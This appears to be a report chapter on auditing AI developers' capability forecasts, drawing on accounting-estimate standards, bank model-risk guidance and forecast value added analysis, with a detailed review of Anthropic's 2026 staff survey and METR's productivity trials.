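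In financial auditing, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* (2022), the Australian text of the international standard ISA 540, defines data as facts that someone observed directly or got from outside the company. Figures that people derive from data count as data only if the technique has a well-established theoretical basis. Anything else is an assumption. By that definition, most estimates of algorithmic efficiency are assumptions, and a forecaster who labels them as data makes the projection look more certain than it is.

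Usage logs record how many sessions staff run with AI tools, how long the tools work on their own, and how much of the resulting code the company keeps. An auditor can recompute the totals from the raw logs and check who counts as a user. Inferring progress from this activity is much harder. METR (2026), in a report on how technical workers use AI, gives the example of researchers who quickly build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to their project. A log would record a large time saving on work the researchers might otherwise never have done.

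Staff surveys are the easiest input to collect and probably the easiest to distort. The auditor needs the blank questionnaire, the list of people invited, every original answer, and records of any later contact with respondents. One published case shows why each of these matters.

### The February 2026 staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". It described Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated and could no longer support this judgement, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. By August its best tests of this kind had saturated as well, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report.

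METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely. Anthropic gave METR the questions, an account of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished evidence.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it immediately, the result would have been compatible with almost even odds. METR rated this a significant issue, and adding more respondents probably could not have fixed it.

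The survey's wording also leaned towards low estimates of the model's abilities. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being its name for a higher level of risk and safeguards, and told staff in the opening that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to stating a survey's purpose, but thought that the title, the opening and especially the table's label could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It rated the problem as minor. Lerner and Tetlock's research on accountability gives some reason to take it more seriously, since people tend to move towards the known views of their audience, and these staff were answering to their employer.

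Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary: fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups, and one did not directly answer.

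Anthropic reasonably went back to people who seemed to have misread the question, but only to those whose answers implied danger. Some of the other eleven may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, but Anthropic didn't ask them. Under this procedure, corrections could only lower the apparent risk. ASA 540 similarly forbids auditors from favouring evidence that supports management's figure over evidence that contradicts it. Anthropic could have sent all 16 people the same written clarification and published their first answers beside the revised ones.

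METR received only summaries of the follow-ups. It had no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone, and it rated this issue as minor too. The weakness is in the design of the exercise, and there is no evidence that Anthropic pressured its staff.

Sixteen is also a small sample. If one in ten of the company's researchers believed the model was close to the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). In a sample this small, one answer can also shift the mean a lot. According to SmarterX, the same people estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one person gave the 700% figure, the mean for the other fifteen was about 115%.

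METR had two objections to the argument Anthropic based on the survey. First, ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration, because AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people controlled only the general direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models with human experts in each field.

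METR still agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone, but by then it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The survey's three-month window had also ended, or nearly ended, when METR published its review in May. An auditor who only compared the forecast with the outcome would therefore have passed it, and Anthropic could have used the same questionnaire for its next, more capable model.

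For future surveys, METR recommended including an answer such as "<1% chance", or a blank for any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and details of how long each person had used the model. Besides surveys, it suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which might give earlier warning.

The review was a weaker independent check because Anthropic could veto its publication throughout. METR started on 6 March and gave Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, but METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions, one on the Risk Report as it then stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR published both and recommended the first, so readers can still see the miscounted answer and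 the criticism of it.

### Felt and measured speed-ups

METR distrusted the staff's answers partly because of its own experiments. Between February and June 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, let them choose tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the programmers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

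That result is now out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so neither interval excludes a small slowdown.

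METR considers these figures only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

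Self-reported gains have grown much faster than measured gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent claimed to do the same tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Two of these three questions should have had nearly equivalent answers but did not. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

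Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, in the middle of METR's first trial. The trial does not refute them, because it studied different people and measured time instead of value, but it gives an auditor a reason to question how reliable their memory is. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

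The trials suggest that a survey can indicate that AI is helping, but a projection should not depend on the size of the claimed gain unless the company has checked some of the claims another way. An auditor can't correct the claims by subtracting 40 points from every survey, because that error came from 16 people using tools that are now obsolete. METR advises companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity, since they may be less biased about an individual's gain. It also wants to survey the same people again later. Its respondents forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027, and asking them again then would show whether they had at least predicted their own future answers.

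### The forecast register

An auditor can do little of this if the company has overwritten its old spreadsheets. A *forecast register* is a dated log of every forecast, with its inputs, later changes, approver and outcome. The table lists the fields, filled in for the developer whose unreleased model, shown as R5, had scored 164.

| Field | What staff record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The next number in an unbroken sequence | 2026-014 |
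| Question | The quantity, the date and the rule for settling the result | Highest index score of any model, released or not, on 1 July 2026, under test protocol 3 |
| Decision | What depends on the answer | When security engineers must finish the safeguards for 170 |
| Author and time | Who made the forecast, and when | Trend analyst, 10 February 2026, 15:20 |
| Data | The files, the cut-off date and anything the author left out, with the reason | Scores of four released models to 1 January; R5 omitted because its tests were incomplete |
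| Method | The code version and settings | Least-squares line, script 2.3, equal weights |
| Naive forecast | The result of a trivial rule | 165.5, from a line joining the oldest and newest scores |
| Method's result | The figure before anyone changes it | 164.2 |
| Override | Who changed the figure, when, by how much and why | Head of evaluations, 12 February, raised to 167 because of R5's early score of 164 |
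| Final forecast | A central figure and a range with a probability | 167, with an 80% chance of 162 to 172 |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and who disagreed | Chief scientist, 13 February; one researcher expected 175 |
| Revisions | Each later figure, beside the earlier ones | 20 April: 169, after managers approved a larger training run |
| Outcome | The result, its date and who determined it | 171 on 1 July, confirmed by an outside tester |
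| Error | The outcome minus each forecast | +4 against February's figure, +2 against April's |
| Fingerprint | A code that detects changes, and who holds a copy | Lodged with an outside evaluator on 13 February |

The question needs the most care, because people can reinterpret a vague question after they know the answer. "Our best model" could mean the best one on sale, which would let the forecaster exclude R5 from the outcome as well as from the data. Anthropic's survey had this problem. When the company reclassified its staff's answers, it argued that some staff had been thinking of a different threshold.

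The register also has to keep the forecast that people acted on separate from later revisions. February's forecast was four points too low and April's was two points too low, but if the security engineers planned their work in February, the February error is the relevant one. A company that scores only its latest revision can make almost any forecasting process look accurate by revising until the day before the result.

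Staff may leave out an embarrassing forecast, so the auditor has to test the register in both directions. The auditor first takes a sample of entries and checks that the data files exist and match. The auditor then takes a sample of decisions, such as chip orders, security schedules and release approvals, and looks for the forecast behind each one. If a decision has no entry, people either relied on a forecast they did not record or had no forecast. The search should include forecasts that a model would stay well below a threshold.

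Banks already keep a similar inventory of the statistical models they use to estimate losses and prices. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes an inventory that covers every model in use or under development, in enough detail to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk matters because several models may share one bad assumption. At an AI developer, the safety team, the chip planners and the finance department might all take their growth rate from the same trend line, so an error in that line would make all three plans wrong.

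### Reproducing the forecast

*Reperformance* is an auditor's attempt to reproduce a forecast from the recorded data and method. For entry 2026-014, the auditor loads the four scores, runs script 2.3 and should get 164.2. If the result is 161, someone has changed the data, the script or the answer, or the entry omits a step. A match shows that the record is complete enough to follow, but not that a straight line was a sensible choice.

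For that, auditors can borrow from ISA 540, the international standard for auditing accounting estimates. Company accounts contain many figures that nobody can observe, such as the share of a bank's loans that borrowers will fail to repay. The IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* has applied to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. Auditors must use at least one of three approaches, and each has a use for capability projections:

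- They can look at events up to the date of their report. If a partly trained model has since scored 168, a forecast of 164 for July needs an explanation.
- They can test how management made the estimate, including its method, data and assumptions and any adjustment to a model's output.
- They can make their own estimate, as a single figure or a range, and compare it with management's.

When the auditor of entry 2026-014 adds R5 to the data and refits the line, the forecast for 1 July becomes 168.8. The head of evaluations had raised the figure, but by less than the data implied. R5's incomplete tests may have justified the caution, and the auditor would want to see that reasoning in the entry.

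Small choices of method can matter just as much. METR published the data from its productivity trials, so outsiders can try other assumptions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) does this for the second trial, in which the overall speed-up was about 6%. It allows for differences between tasks and between programmers, and estimates speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the context. The author deliberately chose some values that favour a high figure, to explore how much the missing tasks might matter, and warned readers not to treat the results as a best guess. An auditor can vary the assumptions behind a forecast in the same way to find out which ones it depends on. If reasonable alternatives move a threshold date from November to July, the company should plan for the whole range.

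ISA 540 also has auditors check whether the assumptions behind an estimate agree with those that management uses elsewhere. This may be its most useful test for an AI developer. If a safety team's forecast assumes that computing will grow threefold next year, but the company has ordered enough chips for fivefold growth, its managers evidently do not believe the forecast. The auditor can find this conflict by comparing the forecast with the chip orders, without knowing how AI will develop.

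Accounting rules define what a loan loss or a pension liability is, and often how to measure it, so auditors can judge whether an estimate is reasonable under those rules. No comparable rules define "aggregate AI capabilities", so an auditor of capability projections can check whether a developer followed its own method but has no outside standard for judging the method itself.

### Looking back at past forecasts

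A *look-back review* compares past forecasts with what happened, to find bias in the forecasting process. ISA 540 requires auditors to review earlier accounting estimates this way before they test the current ones, so that they can judge how far to trust the company's process and where to look more closely.

Under the standard, the review should not use hindsight to question judgements that were appropriate given the information available when management made them. A gap between estimate and outcome counts against the company only if it came from something management knew, or could reasonably have been expected to find out, at the time.

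In entry 2026-014, the final forecast was 167 and the outcome was 171. R5's score existed nine days before the analyst made the forecast, and including it would have raised the forecast to 168.8. About 1.8 points of the four-point error therefore came from leaving out a score that the company already had. The other 2.2 may have come from the larger training run that managers approved in April. The forecasters could hardly have known of that decision in February unless the managers were already discussing it, so the auditor should check the minutes.

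Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single error. If a process is as likely to forecast too low as too high, at least seven of eight independent forecasts will be too low only about 3.5% of the time. An auditor who finds such a record has good reason to suspect bias, even though eight results are far too few to test whether the company's probabilities are well calibrated. Under ISA 540, a review can cover several periods when outcomes take a long time to arrive, as they do for most thresholds. Under the standard, judgements can also indicate bias even if each one is reasonable by itself. For example, a company might be able to defend each exclusion of an unreleased model, even though every exclusion moved the forecast threshold date later.

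US bank supervisors have their own version of the look-back. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 jointly with two other regulators, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that agency's earlier guidance on the same day. Under "outcomes analysis", SR 26-2 describes comparing a model's output with real results, including by *back-testing*, which applies a method to past periods whose results are known. When a model depends heavily on expert judgement, the comparison also helps to assess that judgement. A bank that finds persistent errors beyond its own limits may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

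Back-testing could give an AI developer more results than waiting for new forecasts to come due. The auditor gives the forecasting method only the scores that existed at an earlier date. Bank of England staff took the same approach when they tested rival methods. The risk is that today's data files contain later knowledge, such as a corrected score or a benchmark that people selected because it turned out to be informative. A register that preserves the old files removes most of this risk. It also lets the auditor check whether the developer chose its current method only after trying several others on the same history, which would make the back-test overstate the method's accuracy.

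The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to be objective and the standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior analyst who can see that R5 is missing but cannot get it included lacks that standing.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, so citing it as a binding precedent would be a mistake. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, but that exclusion concerns banks that use such systems as models. A trend line that forecasts an AI system's abilities is an ordinary statistical model, so a developer or a regulator could choose to apply the same principles to it.

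### Time-stamps

All these checks work only if nobody has rewritten the register after learning the outcome. A company can make such rewriting detectable with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short code. This code is the fingerprint in the register's last field. Changing 167 to 170 in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same code under a sound function such as SHA-256.

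On the day of the forecast, the company sends the code to someone outside, who records the date. The recipient learns nothing about the forecast. Months later, the auditor computes the code again from the company's file and compares it with the deposited code. If they match, the file is the one that existed on the recorded date. The company should add a long random string to each entry before computing the code and keep the string with the file. Without the string, an outsider who knew the layout of a short entry could try every plausible score until the codes matched, and so learn the confidential forecast.

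A time-stamp alone does not stop a company from making several contradictory forecasts and later revealing only the one that came true. The register's unbroken numbering helps prevent this. The company can also link the entries in a chain by including the previous entry's code in each new entry before computing that entry's code. Deleting or altering entry 14 then changes the code of every later entry, so the latest deposited code no longer matches. The outside copy is essential because a company that held the only copy of the chain could recalculate all of it.

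Staff can still correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one and gives the reason, much as Anthropic's list of corrections to its system card showed both 70.7% and 70.6%. But they can no longer make the first figure disappear. How well this works depends on when the company deposits its codes. If it does so every Friday, someone can replace Monday's forecast on Thursday without leaving a trace, so the company should deposit the code for an important forecast before anyone acts on it.

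## Measuring whether each step improves the forecast

Entry 2026-014 in the example register holds three forecasts of a score that turned out to be 171. The naive forecast was 165.5 (off by 5.5 points), the analyst's trend line gave 164.2 (off by 6.8), and the head of evaluations raised the analyst's figure to 167 (off by 4). The trend line did slightly worse than the naive forecast, and the override did better than both. An auditor who repeats this comparison over many entries is doing *forecast value added* (FVA) analysis.

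The method comes from sales forecasting. Its best-known advocate there is Michael Gilliland, who worked for the software company SAS. His *FVA* (2013) defines it as the change in a measure of forecasting performance that an analyst can attribute to one step or participant. He compares it to a drug trial in which the naive forecast is the placebo.

For every product and period, the analyst needs the forecast after each step and the actual sales. A company that forecasts 100 products every week has 5,200 such records after a year. The register has to store each step because nobody can rebuild a manager's forecast once it has been overwritten, although the analyst can rebuild the naive forecast later from past sales.

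Gilliland sets out the results in a "stairstep" table. His example uses the average percentage error:

| Step | Average error | FVA against naive forecast | FVA against statistical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | | |
| Statistical forecast | 40% | +10 points | |
| Final forecast, after managers' overrides | 42% | +8 points | −2 points |

A company that looked only at its final error of 42% would not know whether that was good. That error is eight percentage points lower than the naive forecast's. But the software reduced the error by ten points and the managers' adjustments then raised it by two, so this company's forecast would have been more accurate without those adjustments.

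Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, found a similar pattern. Gilliland recounts that two of its managers, Sean Schubert and Ryan Rickard, reported in 2011 that the statistical forecast was five percentage points better than the naive one, and that overrides then took away two of those points. They also plotted the results by product, since an average can hide differences between products, and found that for many products the statistical forecast was considerably worse than the naive one. In SupplyChainBrain's *Implementing Forecast Value-Added Analysis* (2011), the two managers describe how planners took these reports to sales and marketing staff and traced how each forecast had changed. When a step had a negative result, they investigated it before deciding whether to drop it.

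### How often companies lose to a naive forecast

Steve Morlidge, who had worked on financial forecasting at a large multinational, wanted to know how common such results were. For each product, he divided the company's average forecast error by the error of a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. A ratio above 1 means the company would have done better to copy the previous figure. Morlidge's *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* reports two early tests, in which 27% of products at one business and 26% at another had ratios above 1.

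A larger study by Morlidge gave a worse result. It covered about 17,500 products from eight businesses, all of which used statistical forecasting software, and 52% of the products had ratios above 1. The share ranged from 42% to 62% across samples. Morlidge could not tell how much of this came from poor models, bad overrides or demand that nobody could have forecast. Some of it may reflect the products the companies sell, because at least a third of the sales figures were zero, and Rickard had noticed at Newell Rubbermaid that the naive forecast does well when demand is sporadic.

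Experts working under better conditions also often do worse than the naive forecast of "no change". Morlidge reanalysed 334 industrial data series from the M3 competition, a large academic contest between forecasting methods, and found that each of the 24 methods did worse than the naive forecast on more than 30% of the series.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human adjustments typically reduced bias and error for just over half of the products. This supports measuring whether overrides help, rather than banning them or trusting them by default.

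None of these studies covers AI developers, and the rates may not apply to them. Sales forecasters predict thousands of noisy weekly figures, whereas a developer predicts a few figures that mostly rise. That difference also changes which naive forecast is a fair baseline.

### Why the naive forecast must follow the trend

"No change" is a poor forecast for the top score on a capability index, though it is reasonable for next week's shampoo sales, which may go up or down. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Anyone who forecasts "no change" a year ahead should expect to be about 14 points too low, and almost any other method will be more accurate.

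Epoch's published scores allow a test of three simple rules. Each starts from the highest ECI score at the time and forecasts the highest score one year later. The first adds nothing, the second adds the older rate of 6 points, and the third adds whatever the top score gained over the previous twelve months.

| Forecast for | Actual top score | Error of "no change" | Error of "add 6" | Error of "repeat last year's gain" |
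|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 12.4 too low | 6.4 too low | 4.1 too high |
| 1 April 2026 | 158.6 | 13.9 too low | 7.9 too low | 4.2 too high |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.5 | 15.0 too low | 9.0 too low | 2.5 too high |
| Average size | | 13.8 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

A team whose own forecasts for these dates missed by 5 points on average would have an FVA of +8.8 against "no change", +2.8 against the older rate and −1.4 against last year's gain. Because the same work can look excellent, useful or harmful depending on the naive rule it is compared with, a developer should write down its rule before the outcomes arrive and keep to it. Three overlapping years are not enough to show that "repeat last year's gain" is the best rule, but it takes a minute to calculate and allows for growth.

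The rule for making the naive forecast may use only what people knew when they made the forecast being judged. Replying to a reader of a SAS blog, Gilliland said that a three-week forecast should be compared with the actual figure from three weeks before. For a one-year capability projection, the naive forecast can use no scores later than last year's. It would be unfair to judge a forecast from January 2025 against a line rising by 14 points a year, because Epoch estimated that rate from models released up to June 2026.

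The table above breaks this rule in a less obvious way, because it uses the scores as they stood in September 2026. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so older scores can move by a few points. A forecaster in January 2025 would have seen slightly different numbers. Economists face the same problem with growth figures, which statisticians revise for years. Coroneo notes that how accurate a forecast appears depends on which release of the data the evaluator uses. A developer can judge its forecast against the first published score or a later one, but it has to choose in advance and keep that version of the index.

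Growth also changes what counts as a good ratio. Morlidge reasoned that even a perfect forecaster cannot predict random noise. If the noise has variance V and there is no trend, the perfect forecaster's squared error averages V. The "no change" forecaster's averages 2V, because this period's noise and last period's noise both contribute. The best possible ratio of squared errors is thus 0.5, or about 0.7 for ordinary errors. When the underlying level moves, the formula becomes:

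best ratio of squared errors = V ÷ (2V + variance of the period-to-period changes + (average change)²)

Suppose scores scatter around a steady trend of 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 2, so that V is 4. The ratio is then 4 ÷ (8 + 196), or about 0.02, and its square root is 0.14. In Morlidge's supply-chain data, only 5% of products had a ratio below 0.5. On a capability index, a ratio of 0.5 against "no change" would mean that the forecaster had missed most of the trend that a straight line through past scores would have shown. Building the trend into the naive forecast removes most of the 196, which comes from the trend, so the ratio again means roughly what it means for sales forecasts.

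A naive trend fails when the trend breaks, as the ECI's did when reasoning models arrived. People who foresee a break improve the forecast far more than their average FVA over years without one would suggest. Breaks are also rare, so an auditor should report the periods around them separately.

### Error measures for numbers, dates and probabilities

Gilliland's method works with any measure of error, and sales companies usually choose percentage error. Percentage error is the wrong choice for a capability index because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a miss of 5 points at a score of 150 is an error of 3.3%. If Epoch had fixed the two models at 30 and 50, the same miss would be an error of 10%. The average absolute error in index points avoids this problem. The auditor should show the average signed error next to it, because forecasts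 that are always 4 points too low need a different fix from forecasts that miss by 4 points in both directions.

Some measures of ability, such as METR's time horizon, grow exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the horizon, which turns its growth into a roughly straight line. Auditors should score forecasts on the same logarithmic scale, where forecasting 10 hours when the answer is 20 is as large a miss as forecasting 20 when the answer is 40. If they measured errors in hours instead, the second miss would count twice as much, and the latest forecasts would dominate every average.

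An auditor who wants to combine benchmarks with different scales can divide the error after a step by the error before it, and average those ratios. Paul Goodwin, in a 2018 guide quoted in a reader's comment on SAS's *Webinar* (2020), reports that researchers recommend one such measure, the average relative MAE, for assessing forecast value added (FVA) across many products. It uses the geometric mean. If a team halves the model's error on one benchmark and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. An auditor who took their ordinary average, 1.25, would wrongly conclude that the team makes the forecasts worse overall. The geometric mean is 1, which means no overall change.

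Dates are harder to score. The obvious measure is the number of months between the forecast and actual dates, with a sign to show which came first, because the security team loses time only when a threshold is crossed early. But some thresholds have not yet been crossed when the auditor arrives. Suppose a team expects models to reach five dangerous abilities in December, but they reach two in June, when the audit takes place. Those two forecasts were six months too late, and the other three have no error yet. An auditor who scored only those two would find a strong bias toward late forecasts that may not exist.

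It is better to ask forecasters to divide their probability among several periods, including "later than all of these". *Reply to the Commentaries* (Tichy, 2024) argues for scoring probabilistic forecasts with the *ranked probability score*. At the end of each period, the auditor takes the total probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by then and subtracts 1 if it has happened or 0 if it has not. The score is the sum of the squared differences, and lower is better.

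Suppose a model crosses a threshold in the second quarter. Two forecasters had each given 10% to the first quarter and 20% to the second. One put 40% on the third quarter, 20% on the fourth and 10% on later. The other put 10%, 20% and 40% on those periods. Their scores are 0.60 and 1.02. The scores differ because the first forecaster put more of the remaining probability close to the correct quarter. If no model crosses the threshold all year, the outcome is "later" and the auditor can still score both.

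The usual measure for a single yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Absolute error gives forecasters bad incentives here. Joannes Vermorel, chief executive of the supply-chain software company Lokad, made this point about slow-selling goods in a debate Lokad hosted. A sales forecast of zero often has the lowest absolute error for such goods, but a shop shouldn't plan on selling none.

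Dangerous capabilities pose the same problem. If a model has a 10% chance of crossing a threshold each quarter, a forecaster who always gives 0% has an average absolute error of 0.10. One who correctly gives 10% has an average error of 0.18, and so appears worse. The Brier score ranks them correctly, averaging 0.10 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second. The difference is small, so an auditor would need many quarters to see it.

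Vermorel also argued that FVA does not suit probabilistic forecasts, because sales staff will never edit a whole probability distribution. His opponent, the supply-chain consultant Jeff Baker, replied that companies can add ranges to their forecasts, and that the forecasting specialist Stefan de Kok had described a variant called "stochastic value added". Vermorel may well be right about a sales department with thousands of products, but a safety team that makes a dozen important projections a year has time to state probabilities, and managers who disagree can record their own.

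### Five steps in a capability projection

At an AI developer, the auditor would compare five figures: the naive trend, the statistical model's forecast, the evaluation team's figure after discussion, the figure leadership approves, and the figure the company publishes. All five must answer the same question about the same date, and staff must record each one before the next person sees it. If the team hears what the chief executive expects before it writes down its own figure, some of the chief executive's influence will be counted as the team's forecast value added (FVA).

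The Bank of England already makes this kind of comparison. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, test its published forecasts against a run of its COMPASS model without the judgements that people normally add. The 2022 rise in energy prices affected both forecasts alike, so the comparison helps the Bank distinguish errors caused by bad luck from those caused by bad judgement.

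The following figures are invented. In January, April, July and October 2025, a developer forecasts its capability index one year ahead. The table gives the absolute errors in index points.

| Step | January | April | July | October | Average | FVA of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive trend | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | |
| Statistical model | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.75 | +1.75 |
| Team judgement | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | +0.5 |
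| Leadership approval | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 | −2.75 |
| Published figure | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 | 0 |

The model's forecast had 1.75 points less error than the naive trend, and the team removed another half a point. Leadership then added 2.75 points of error, and the company published leadership's figure unchanged, so the published forecast was half a point worse than the naive trend. Publication, the fifth step, added no error here, but that will not always be true. A company may round the figure, or replace it with a phrase such as "substantial progress", which nobody can score. If the company publishes only such a phrase, the auditor should record that the public received no testable forecast.

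Leadership's changes made the forecast worse in all four quarters, by 3, 3, 1 and 4 points, but these results don't establish that leadership harms accuracy. A paired t-test gives a probability of only about 2% that chance alone would produce an average difference this large in either direction. However, the test assumes that the four results are independent, and they are not.

The January forecast covers January 2025 to January 2026, and the April forecast covers April 2025 to April 2026, so they share nine of their twelve months. All four forecasts include the last three months of 2025. If surprises arrive evenly over time, the correlation is about 0.75 between neighbouring forecasts, 0.5 between forecasts two quarters apart, and 0.25 between the first and last. The average across all six pairs is 0.58. The four forecasts are therefore worth about one and a half independent ones, by the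 formula for correlated forecasts given earlier.

Leadership's FVA depends heavily on the one period measured. Suppose that every forecast in the table was too low, that leadership had cut the team's figures by 3, 3, 1 and 4 points because it expected slower progress, and that the index rose by 14 points a year. If the index had risen by only 6, all four outcomes would have been 8 points lower. The team's forecasts would have been too high by 5, 4, 3 and 3 points, an average error of 3.75. Leadership's would have missed by 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. The same cuts would have given leadership an FVA of +2.25 instead of −2.75. The table therefore shows that leadership wrongly expected slow progress once, but not whether it usually misjudges the pace of progress.

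### Getting enough forecasts

The number of additional results the auditor needs depends on the size of the effect. If leadership's effect has a standard deviation of 3 points across forecasts, and the auditor again accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting real harm, about eight independent forecasts would be enough to detect an average loss of 2.75 points. Detecting an average loss of 1 point would take about 56. Annual forecasts that don't overlap yield only one result a year, so collecting eight would take eight years.

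The statistical model is the easiest step to test, because the auditor can back-test it against the naive trend over many past periods. The auditor can't back-test human judgement, because people who already know what happened in 2025 can't forecast it without hindsight. To test the human steps, the company has to collect new forecasts, and there are several ways to get them faster.

A model's scores on different benchmarks tend to move together, so extra benchmarks help most if they come from unrelated fields, such as biology, hacking and long office tasks. Forecasts one month or one quarter ahead can be checked sooner, and their periods need not overlap, but they are weak evidence of whether a manager's changes improve annual forecasts.

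Training runs are perhaps the best source of test cases. Before each run, the model, the team and the responsible manager could each record a forecast of what a partly trained version will score at a set point. Runs that use different data or methods will surprise the forecasters in different ways.

Senior leaders seldom review forecasts this small, so these records would provide little evidence about the step that made the forecast worse in the invented example. The company could ask its leaders to give a figure for each of a random sample of these small forecasts, and nobody would have to act on the answers. Random selection matters because leaders who choose which forecasts to change will pick unusual cases, and their results on those may not apply to the rest.

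### The case against FVA

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, Conor Doherty (2024) accepts that the method is useful as a one-off demonstration of how badly people adjust forecasts, but rejects it as a permanent management tool. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells an alternative based on automated decisions, and Gilliland worked for a company that sells forecasting software. Because both had a commercial interest, their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

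Doherty's central complaint is that greater accuracy does not always make a forecast more valuable, since a company can spend more on improving a forecast than the improvement earns. Vermorel added in the debate that forecasts with 90% and 60% accuracy may lead to the same order, for instance when a supplier has a minimum quantity. The same is true of capability projections. If the threshold is 170, the security team would conclude from a forecast of either 150 or 155 that it has time, so the difference hardly matters. The difference between 168 and 171 matters a great deal because only 171 is above the threshold.

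Forecast errors can be weighted by their consequences. In SAS's *FVA Interview with Jonathon Karelse* (2015), the forecasting consultant recommends weighting them by profit so that staff concentrate on the products that affect earnings. For an AI developer, the important distinction is whether a forecast is too low or too high.

Suppose that a team's four forecasts are 4 and 1 points too low and 2 and 3 points too high, for an average error of 2.5. Leadership raises each forecast by 4 points as a precaution. One becomes exact and the others are 3, 6 and 7 points too high, so the average error rises to 4 and leadership's FVA is −1.5. But if each point of underestimate counts five times, because underestimates leave engineers without time to build safeguards, the team's weighted average error is 7.5 and leadership's is still 4, so leadership's FVA becomes +3.5. By this measure, the precaution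 made the forecasts more useful even though it made them less accurate. The company has to fix the weight before it knows the outcomes, because a weight chosen afterwards can justify nearly any override. The auditor should also report the unweighted result, so that readers can see how much the FVA depends on the weight.

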